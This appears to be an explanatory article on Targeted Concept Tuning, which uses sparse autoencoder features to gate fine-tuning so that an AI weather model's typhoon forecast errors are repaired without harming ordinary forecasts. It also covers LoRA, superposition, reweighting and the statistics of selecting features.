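# Using sparse autoencoder features to aim fine-tuning at a model's rare failures

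## What is the proposal, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Fine-tuning guided by sparse autoencoder features is a way to repair a trained neural network that does well on ordinary inputs but badly on a few rare ones. A second, much smaller network, the sparse autoencoder, identifies signals inside the model that accompany its failures, and further training then acts only where those signals appear. *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest version so far, called Targeted Concept Tuning (TaCT), for a weather model that forecasts ordinary days well but misjudges typhoons.

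Ren and colleagues use Baguan, a weather model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each forecast back in as the next input gives longer forecasts. They report that Baguan is about as accurate overall as traditional physics-based forecasting. It forecasts typhoons less well, but this has little effect on a global average because tropical cyclones take up only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure in its benchmark of recent AI weather models.

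Other models have the same weakness. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) tested AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 70 storms from 2025 and found that it underestimated maximum wind by 28.8 knots on average. The errors are mostly in strength rather than position. In the benchmark by Chalumeau and colleagues, the AI model FGN located storms better than the Centre's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases they scored, but it still underestimated peak winds, even after further training on operational data.

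Changing the model's internals probably can't remove all of this error. Allen and colleagues attribute part of it to a grid of roughly 0.25 degrees, which is too coarse to resolve the core of a cyclone. Baguan and many of its rivals also train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates peak cyclone winds, so at best they can match the storms in ERA5.

### The proposal in four steps

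1. Decompose. At one layer of the model, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the internal numbers as a sum of learned features, only a few of them active at a time.
2. Select. Run the model on a failure set, meaning examples of the errors or of the rare events that stand in for them (Ren and colleagues used 438 typhoon samples from 2021). The features active on these examples are the candidates.
3. Test. Hold the input fixed, change the strengths of the candidates, and see which changes bring the forecast error down. This is a counterfactual test. Keep the features that matter most.
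4. Gate. Add a small trainable module to the model, whose own weights stay frozen, and let the module act only where at least one of the kept features is stronger than a set threshold.

Ren and colleagues say "concept" where most other researchers say "feature", which gives the method its name. They report that it cut the error of 72-hour forecasts of typhoon pressure by 9.3%, with little change in other variables.

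The proposal assumes that the model represents the conditions behind its typhoon errors as a few separable features. If it does, training can target those features without changing the model's behavior on ordinary days. If the same features are also active on calm days, or if the errors have no distinct representation at that layer, the gate will open when it shouldn't or fail to open when it should.

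### Activations, layers and fine-tuning

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes lists of numbers, multiplies them by matrices of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Baguan cuts the weather map into patches, and each patch has its own list of numbers at every layer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token also has its own list at every layer. The list that a layer produces for one patch or token is an activation, a vector *h* of *d* numbers. Each number is, loosely, a neuron. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

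During training, a network makes predictions, a loss function measures how wrong they are, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this process on new examples, starting from the weights of a trained model. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, so the update contains as many numbers as the model. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that is 175 billion numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses the difficulty of storing a new copy of the model for every task.

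For rare failures, the bigger worry is that the model uses the same weights for every input. A change that strengthens the forecast of a typhoon also enters the calculation for a quiet day over Europe, and nothing in the procedure confines the change to typhoons. When further training causes a model to lose earlier abilities, the loss is usually called forgetting.

### Adapters and LoRA

An adapter is a small trainable module added to a frozen base model, "base" meaning the model as it was before the repair. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common kind. Take a weight matrix W₀ in the base model. LoRA leaves it as it is and adds a correction:

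W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, thin matrix with *r* columns, and A is a short, wide one with *r* rows. Their product has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is at most *r*, which limits how varied the correction can be. The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Training then changes only A and B.

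Suppose W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes 1,000,000 weights. With *r* = 8, A and B have 8,000 numbers each, so there are 16,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the original. In general, A and B together have r(n_in + n_out) numbers, while the full matrix has n_in × n_out (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. This took 4.5 million trainable parameters at rank 4 and 35.8 million at rank 32, which is under 0.4% of the model.

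A LoRA adapter has few parameters, but it changes the layer's output for nearly every input vector *x*, because the term it adds, (α/r)BA*x*, is rarely zero. Prasanth K found that the change was spread over every dimension of the activation. LoRA therefore restricts the form of an update but not which inputs it affects. Ren and colleagues describe ordinary LoRA as a special case of their scheme in which the gate is always open.

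With standard LoRA, one can add BA into W₀ after training and run the model at its original speed. Gating loses this advantage, because an adapter that acts on only some patches has to stay separate from W₀.

### Superposition, and why single neurons make poor targets

The proposal needs an autoencoder because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron stood for one thing, we could find the typhoon neuron and use it to aim fine-tuning. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

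Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in networks small enough to visualize. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

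Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also reads as about 0.31 on each neighbour. This is the drawback of packing in extra features, and Elhage and colleagues call it interference. It does little harm while features are rare, because two neighbours seldom appear together and a nonlinear function can filter out small false readings. The tradeoff is better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks, and they say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

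At least one study has directly compared autoencoder features with neurons in a weather model. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with 512 numbers in each activation. They measured how well any single feature or neuron marked the places where a tropical cyclone was present, using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best feature scored 0.48, while the best neuron scored 0.01, about what guessing would give.

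That is strong evidence against aiming a repair at single neurons, but weaker evidence for autoencoders, because a plain classifier using all 512 numbers would be much harder to beat than one neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ask for a comparison with such a classifier whenever researchers know their target in advance, as they do with typhoons.

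### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation *h*, turns it into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds *h* from that list. In the form that Ren and colleagues use:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix and adds another offset, which gives one score per feature. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero. The resulting values are the strengths of the features on this input. The second line is the decoder. Every feature has a fixed vector, called its decoder direction, and the decoder multiplies each vector by its feature's strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the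 squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

Earlier SAEs used a penalty on the total of the feature strengths instead of TopK. The penalty encourages zeros but also shrinks the values that should be nonzero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed that keeping only the *k* largest strengths gives better reconstructions at the same sparsity, and they scaled the method to 16 million features on GPT-4. The SAE in TaCT is much smaller. It reads layer 18 of Baguan and has 15,360 features, of which at most 320 are active on any patch.

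Some features never become active, and researchers call these dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no precautions. With better initial weights and an extra loss term that gives dead features something to learn from, they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. The death rate also depends heavily on the model under study. With identical settings, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They traced most of the difference to activations in which a few dimensions hold large, nearly constant values. Features that point away from those values never become active. Subtracting the average activation first removes this cause, and Ren and colleagues do this and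 also use the extra loss term. A dead feature can't open a gate, so a high death rate would leave TaCT with fewer usable features than the total of 15,360 suggests.

### One decomposition by hand

Suppose an activation has three numbers, h = (2.0, 1.0, 0.1), and an SAE has five features and keeps the two with the largest scores. To keep the arithmetic short, both offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying *h* by the feature's decoder direction entry by entry and adding the products.

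| Feature | Decoder direction | Score | After ReLU | After keeping the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −0.68 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (2.0, 1.0, 0). This omits the input's 0.1 in the third coordinate, so the reconstruction loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

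The first neuron's value of 2.0 is the sum of 1.2 from feature 1 and 0.8 from feature 2, but the value alone doesn't show how much came from each. If feature 1 was associated with typhoons and feature 2 with something harmless, a gate that opened whenever the first neuron was high would open for both, while a gate on feature 1 would open only for typhoons.

Steering means changing feature strengths or activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. In the same example, doubling the strength of feature 1 adds another 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activation, giving (3.2, 2.6, 0.1). The 0.1 is the part of the activation missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping this error, because removing it would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

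MacMillan and Ouellette steered GraphCast in this way during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. They multiplied the strength of the cyclone feature by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every forecast step. Larger factors made the storm stronger and smaller ones made it weaker, with little change to its path, though the largest produced a runaway storm that made no physical sense. Steering requires someone to choose the size of the change, whereas a gated adapter learns from data what to add and uses the feature only to decide where to add it.

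### What an SAE does not guarantee

An SAE learns without labels. Its loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, whether or not those features match weather phenomena such as typhoons. Some of the features in GraphCast follow the model's internal mesh rather than any weather. A single phenomenon also may not correspond to a single feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe splitting, where a concept is spread over several features, and absorption, where a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. Either way, a feature can be inactive while the phenomenon it seems to represent is present, so a gate that relied on that feature alone could stay closed during a storm.

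The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect, and the errors are sometimes large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. TaCT avoids the worst of this problem at the gating step, because the adapter adds its change to the original activation and the SAE only determines whether the change is applied. In the counterfactual test, however, the later layers receive the reconstructed activation. Ren and colleagues try to limit the damage by training the SAE so that those layers give nearly the same output as they would with the original.

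The names given to features are hypotheses. Ren and colleagues gave a multimodal language model, one that handles images as well as text, a summary of where each feature was active and what the weather was like there, and asked for three candidate phenomena in order of confidence. The model produced labels such as "Transient Waves" and "Tropical Cyclone Barotropic Core". Gao and colleagues warn that explanations of features can be too broad. For a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "the word *stop*" gets a high score but is wrong. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the same doubt about their cyclone feature, which might only have been measuring how fast the air rotates at middle latitudes. They ran their steering experiment partly to find out.

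A wrong name for a feature does not harm the forecasts, because the gate uses only the feature's strength. It would matter a lot for Ren and colleagues' further claim that the chosen features reveal the model's biases.

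## Why does ordinary fine-tuning either miss rare events or overfit them?

Training lowers the average loss over thousands of forecasts, and a handful of bad ones hardly changes that average. Weighting the bad forecasts more heavily increases their effect on training, but the model may then memorise their accidental details instead of learning what they have in common.

### The arithmetic of the average

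If a fraction *p* of the training examples are rare, the average loss is

L = (1 − p)L_C + pL_R

where L_C is the mean loss on the common examples and L_R is the mean loss on the rare ones. Take 10,000 invented examples: 9,990 ordinary days with a loss of 1 each, and 10 storms with a loss of 5 each. The storms contribute 50 to a total of 10,040, or about 0.5%. Cutting their loss from 5 to 1 would lower the average from 1.004 to 1.000, and a change that made ordinary forecasts 0.4% worse would cancel the gain. Training also works through the data in small random batches. With 32 examples in each, about 97% of batches contain no storm at all.

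To give the storms half of the total loss, each one needs a weight *w* where 50*w* = 9,990, so *w* is about 200. Ten examples then provide half the training signal, and each storm counts as much as about 1,000 ordinary days.

Real imbalance can be worse than one in a thousand. Ren and colleagues cite a probability below 0.039% that a typhoon forms in a given 5-by-5-degree region within 24 hours. Typhoons are fairly common, however, when counted by whole global maps instead of by region. Their 438 typhoon samples came from a pool of 1,460, which matches the number of six-hour steps in a year, so about 30% of the global maps qualified.

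### How under-fitting turns into memorising

Suppose 1 unit of the loss on every example, whether a storm or an ordinary day, comes from noise that no forecast could predict. The other 4 units on each storm come from a consistent underestimate, which training could correct. But a flexible network can also fit the noise in its training examples, for instance by tying a correction to the exact pressure pattern around one storm. This lowers the training loss without improving forecasts of new storms.

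Memorising the noise in ten storms reduces the total loss by 0.1% without weights (10 units out of 10,040) and by 10% with a weight of 200 (2,000 out of 19,990). The weight multiplies the reduction from learning the real pattern by the same factor, and ten storms provide little evidence for distinguishing that pattern from noise.

Both failures appear in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025), which compares ways of correcting cyclone intensity forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. Linear regression had a high error even on its training storms, 0.72. A convolutional network that read the weather maps directly had a training error of only 0.12, but its error on validation storms was 0.63. A simpler neural network had errors of 0.52 in training and 0.56 in validation. It also had the lowest error on the final test storms, 0.45, compared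 with 0.56 for the convolutional network and 0.65 for linear regression. These were separate models that corrected Pangu-Weather's output, so the results show how easily a network memorises cyclones but not how fine-tuning affects ordinary forecasts.

### Why one update affects both groups

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Write g_C for the gradient of the common loss and g_R for the gradient of the rare loss. A small step of size η that lowers the rare loss changes the weights by −ηg_R, and the common loss then changes by approximately

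ΔL_C ≈ −η(g_C · g_R)

The dot product g_C · g_R multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The step helps both groups when the dot product is positive, but when it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that lowers the rare loss raises the common loss.

Conflict is what one should expect in a fully trained base model. At a minimum of the average loss the total gradient is zero, so (1 − p)g_C + pg_R = 0, which means g_C = −[p/(1 − p)]g_R. Unless both are zero, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The price is low at first: with *p* at 0.001, each unit taken off the mean storm loss adds about 0.001 to the mean ordinary loss. It rises as the weights move further. (Real models stop short of an exact minimum, so their gradients may conflict less than this.)

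A minimal example is a model with one adjustable number, *b*, which it adds to every forecast. The correct value of *b* is 2 for storms and 0 for ordinary days. With squared error and the same unit of noise as before, L_C = 1 + b² and L_R = 1 + (2 − b)², so the losses start at 1 and 5. If each storm has weight *w*, the best value of *b* is 2w/(999 + w).

| Weight on each storm | Best *b* | Storm loss | Ordinary loss |
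|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 4.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 4.31 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 3.78 | 1.11 |
| 999 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 1.03 | 4.31 |

No weight brings both losses close to 1, because *b* acts on every input. A second parameter that acted only on storms would have a gradient of zero on ordinary days, so its dot product with the storm gradient would also be zero. Training it could improve predictions for storms without making those for ordinary days worse. A gate is meant to create such parameters.

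A large network already has some of this freedom, since it can respond differently to a storm and to a calm sea, so weights that serve both groups may well exist. But training has to find them from ten storms, and the network may again memorise those storms instead.

### Resampling and reweighting

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples, while resampling draws them more often. Drawing each storm 200 times as often gives the same gradient on average as weighting its loss by 200, and neither method adds new storms to the training data. Resampling whole weather maps has an even weaker effect. If 30% of maps contain a typhoon, training on those maps alone raises the share of typhoon patches only about threefold.

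Reweighting can also lose its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weighting one class against the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had mostly gone. Models with different weights ended up agreeing on 82% of the test images, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which hides some disagreement, but the weights evidently mattered little by the end. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

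Importance weights determine how a network trades off errors on different examples. A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't face this trade-off, because it can keep lowering the loss on all of them together, so the effect of the weights fades. For linear classifiers, earlier theory showed that long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on the nearest points and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep networks and formally explained the fading. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested for the fading again on synthetic data and images, and found it in both.

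Experiments have given conflicting results on one remedy, L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of the example weights, but the 2025 re-test found that it made little difference on separable data after 10,000 passes. Even if it works, as Byrd and Lipton point out, the influence of the example weights then depends on the strength of the regularisation, and nobody has a principled way to choose that strength.

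All of these experiments concern classification, whereas forecasting is regression. The nearest equivalent in regression is a network that reproduces every training example exactly, so that every loss is zero whatever its weight. No weather model comes close to fitting four decades of global weather exactly, but a flexible one might come close on a small failure set. This may explain an apparent disagreement in the weather literature. Ren and colleagues, citing earlier work, assert that resampling and reweighting stop working under extreme imbalance. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) that weighted losses can improve the learning of rare events, provided the training data contain some. They can both be right if Ren and colleagues mean training on a few hundred maps and Sun and colleagues mean training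 on the full archive.

### Early stopping, penalties and small adapters

Early stopping ends training before the network memorises its examples, while importance weights still have an effect. When Byrd and Lipton used these weights to correct for a change in the mix of classes, accuracy improved at first, but the gain wore off. But choosing when to stop requires rare examples held out of training. With only ten storms in the data, holding out three leaves seven to learn from, and three are too few for a reliable estimate.

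Another remedy adds a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², on the distance between the new weights θ and the base model's weights θ₀. In the one-number model, training on storms alone with a penalty of λb² gives b = 2/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 1 gives b = 1, the same result as giving storms a weight of 999, so the penalty offers no better trade-off than reweighting. It can do more in a large network, where many sets of weights fit the storms and the ones nearest the base model are likely to do less damage. But the distance between weights only roughly indicates how much the forecasts change, because some weights affect them far more than others.

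Fisher information estimates how much each weight in a model matters by measuring how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to choose which weights to update for a new weather task, with some randomness to keep the choice stable. This limits how many weights change, but the changed weights still affect the model's predictions on ordinary days.

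Small adapters leave less room for memorising, but they don't remove the conflict. *b* is in effect an adapter with a single parameter, and it harmed ordinary forecasts whenever it helped storms. An adapter can also be too small. Cao and colleagues report that existing small-adapter methods fell well short of full fine-tuning on three weather tasks, while their own method matched it with fewer trainable parameters. This evidence is indirect, because those tasks adapted a model to new uses rather than repairing rare failures. Adapters with learned gates vary their effect with the input, and TaCT's comparison with LoRA tests whether a gate based on features does better than no gate.

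### Errors that come from the target

Some typhoon errors come from having to give a single forecast for an uncertain outcome, not from rarity, so more data would not remove them. Suppose that, given the current state of the atmosphere, there is a 10% chance that a storm's central pressure will drop by 40 hectopascals (hPa) and a 90% chance that it won't change. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, a drop of 4 hPa, which will almost certainly not happen. Ren and colleagues use absolute error instead, and the forecast that minimises its expected value is the median, which here is no change.

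*Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the error in cyclone intensity to this effect and another part to the training data. In the western North Pacific, peak winds taken from ERA5 were off by 7.74 metres per second, compared with 5.69 for an analysis on a finer grid. Giving a weight of 200 to storms whose recorded winds are too weak would train the model more strongly to reproduce that error.

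If the target is part of the problem, models that forecast a range of outcomes should do better on extremes, and for heat they do. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of these models, FGN and GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Of the temperatures that broke local records, 39–45% were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still did better on broader measures of skill for extremes.

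So ordinary training doesn't always fail on rare events, but heat records may be an easy case. Wessel and colleagues count a temperature as a record if it exceeds the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so a record in one place can resemble ordinary heat in another.

The same two models locate cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble but predict peak winds less accurately, even after fine-tuning on the European Centre's operational analyses, which contain stronger storms than ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the distribution of forecast winds stayed closer to that of ERA5, the data from the first round of training, than to that of the analyses. The models got the relation between wind and pressure about right, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 against −0.88 in the analyses, so they captured the structure of a storm and mainly missed its strength. Fine-tuning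 seems to have left a rare failure in place, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance to the earlier training data doesn't prove those data caused it.

### Few examples, or none

An event can be rare because the training data contain few examples of it or none. Labeling and weighting examples can help only if the data contain some.

*UniExtreme* (Ni, Zhang and Liu, 2025) tried to make better use of labelled extremes. The model forecasts weather over the United States one hour ahead, using records of 18 types of event, such as floods and tornadoes. It stores regional weather patterns from past events, grouped by type, along with an equal number of normal patterns, and blends the most relevant ones into its input. The loss is unweighted. Compared with GraphCast, the best rival by mean absolute error, UniExtreme cut the error by 11% in extreme regions and by 15% overall, so most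 of the gain came from a better model overall. The gap between the two errors barely moved, from 2.99 to 2.88 on a normalised scale, and it grew from 49% to 56% of the overall error. The labels did help somewhat, since replacing the stored events with random patterns made the forecasts worse, and for sea-level pressure the gap was 37% smaller than the best rival's.

Sun and colleagues ran a controlled test on events with no training examples. They call these events gray swans, meaning they are physically possible but stronger than any in the record. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another on data with a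 random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different starting weights, then tested all of them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, but still underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It scored about the same as the other versions on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual measures did not reveal the failure.

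The training data still contained cyclones outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the storms' different energy sources, since tropical cyclones draw on heat released by condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature contrasts. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were useful. Models trained without those from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic forecast Category 5 storms there much better than the model trained without any strong tropical cyclones. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as with the full data. Whether the training data covered a storm therefore depended on the kind of storm, not on its location or pressure alone.

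The experiment covers one fairly old model, and the strongest storms in its training data were much weaker than those in the test. Newer models may extrapolate further. Still, whether a pattern was rare in training or absent from it matters a great deal for a repair guided by features. Baguan trained on decades of typhoons, so it had the chance to learn features for them that TaCT could find. A base model that never trained on a pattern may have no feature for it, in which case the gate would not activate.

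Adding synthetic examples to the training data could make an absent pattern merely rare. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and use gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes in the initial conditions that produce a more extreme outcome. They turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that struck the US East Coast much as Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest training data as one use for such storms. Sun and colleagues also favour synthetic storms, preferably from physics-based models, but warn that nobody yet knows how to place them in a realistic global map without causing unphysical forecasts.

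## How are features linked to failures found?

Researchers start with a failure set and a control set of inputs on which the model does well. They run the base model on both, record how strongly each SAE feature activates, and look for features whose activation differs between the two sets. The result depends heavily on how they choose the sets and how many features they compare.

### Building a failure set

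The direct method is to check each output against the right answer. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify an image by picking the label that fits best. They ran CLIP on three standard image collections and labelled its mistakes as errors. They also corrupted some images with noise or blur and altered others to mislead the model. If CLIP misclassified one of these changed images, they put the image in one of two further error classes. If CLIP classified it correctly, they labelled it correct.

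Forecasts are harder to label because every forecast is somewhat wrong, and someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Ren and colleagues avoid this decision by using rare events in place of failures. Their 438 samples are weather maps with typhoons, whether or not Baguan forecast them badly.

Some invented numbers show what this costs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 maps contain a typhoon, and that the model forecasts 30 of those badly, along with 45 of the other 900. The typhoon maps then include 70 good forecasts and leave out 45 of the 75 bad ones. A comparison between typhoon maps and the rest will mostly turn up features that detect typhoons. To find out what goes wrong in a typhoon, it would be better to compare the 30 bad typhoon forecasts with the 70 good ones. (TaCT's next step does use the forecast error on each map, so storms that Baguan already handles well should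 have less influence on the final choice.)

Labelled errors need careful controls too. A language model tends to answer wrongly when it is unsure, so comparing wrong answers with right ones may find only features for uncertainty. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one of four answer choices, and left out the middle half of the questions by confidence.

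When a failure unfolds over many steps, it matters when the failure began. A robot's attempt at a task may go well for some time before it fails, so *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed attempt as failing only from its onset. The onset is either the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that this one never reaches, whichever is earlier. Similarly, a 72-hour forecast from Baguan takes 12 steps, and if a storm is too weak at the end, the error may have begun at any of them.

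### Ranking features

The simplest ranking uses the difference in mean strength. For feature *i*, with failure set F and controls C,

Δ_i = (1/|F|) Σ_{x∈F} z_i(x) − (1/|C|) Σ_{x∈C} z_i(x)

Dividing Δ_i by the feature's standard deviation within the groups gives Cohen's *d*, which makes features with different scales comparable. Here are two invented features on four failures and four controls:

| Feature | Strength on failures | Strength on controls | Δ | *d* |
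|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| B | 14, 6, 12, 8 | 11, 5, 9, 7 | 2.0 | 0.63 |

B ranks first by Δ, but its strengths vary so much within each group that a gap of 2 means little. A ranks first by *d* and would make a better gate, because a threshold of 1.5 would catch three of the four failures and none of the controls. Ren and colleagues use ranking by activation difference as one baseline for their own method.

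A rank test uses only the order of the strengths, so a single extreme value can't dominate the result. This suits SAE features, which are mostly zero with a few large values. The Mann–Whitney test takes every pair of one failure and one control and counts how often the failure has the higher strength, with a tie counting as half. The count is 15 out of 16 pairs for A and 11 out of 16 for B, or 0.94 and 0.69 as shares. This share is called the AUROC. It is 0.5 for a feature unrelated to failure and 1 when every failure has a higher strength than every control.

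The third method is to train a classifier on many features at once. Logistic regression, the usual choice, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted strengths and turns the sum into a probability of failure. It can combine weak signals, and a negative weight lets it use a feature that is absent when the model fails. With thousands of weights and a few hundred cases, it can also memorise the training cases, so its AUROC is informative only on cases held out of training.

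### Tens of thousands of features, a few hundred cases

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no link to failure. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one in twenty unrelated features passes by chance. An SAE the size of TaCT's, with 15,360 features, could therefore produce up to about 770 false positives. If 20 features had a real link and all of them passed, roughly 97% of the features that passed would be false positives.

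The standard solution is a stricter limit on the *p*-value. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and the Holm correction is slightly more lenient and works through the *p*-values in order. With 24,576 features, the strictest limit is about two in a million. If the two groups are the same size, a Mann–Whitney test needs at least 12 failures and 12 controls to reach that limit, even when every failure scores higher than every control. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the usual ways of validating features, including causal tests, limits the share of false discoveries. It proposes comparing each feature with a knockoff, a synthetic copy that has no link to the outcome, and counting the feature as real only if it does clearly better than its copy.

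Related cases make things worse because these tests assume that cases are independent. A ten-day typhoon supplies 40 six-hourly maps of much the same storm, so 438 maps hold much less evidence than 438 separate storms would. To address this problem, Ahmed and colleagues sensibly let a feature keep its name on held-out data only if it is active in at least five attempts and no single attempt accounts for more than half of its activity.

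Correction removes differences that arise by chance, but it doesn't explain the ones that remain. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the second name. It failed on 61. They compared the activations of all 24,576 features of an SAE between failures and successes, and 146 features passed the Holm correction. The strongest averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a *d* of 2.93, and its published label was about cryptographic keys. The object given was "the keys" in 45 of the sentences. GPT-2 failed on 42 of these and on only 19 of the other 255, so the feature was linked to failure because it detected the word "keys".

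Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the search on five randomly generated sets of sentences. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences in every set, but this feature ranked first in only one. Removing the feature from the activations didn't restore the model's accuracy, so it probably didn't cause the failures, at least not on its own.

That matters less for a gate, which has to open where the model fails. This feature was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. But the gate would presumably also open on any text about encryption, and the 300 sentences could not show this. The controls therefore need to include a broad sample of the ordinary inputs that the repair is not meant to affect.

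Without the "keys" sentences, only 19 failures remained and 5 features passed. Another way to report such a search is to list every feature with a *d* above 0.8 in either direction, which gives 31 features. If feature strengths followed a normal distribution, chance alone could produce about 20 such features.

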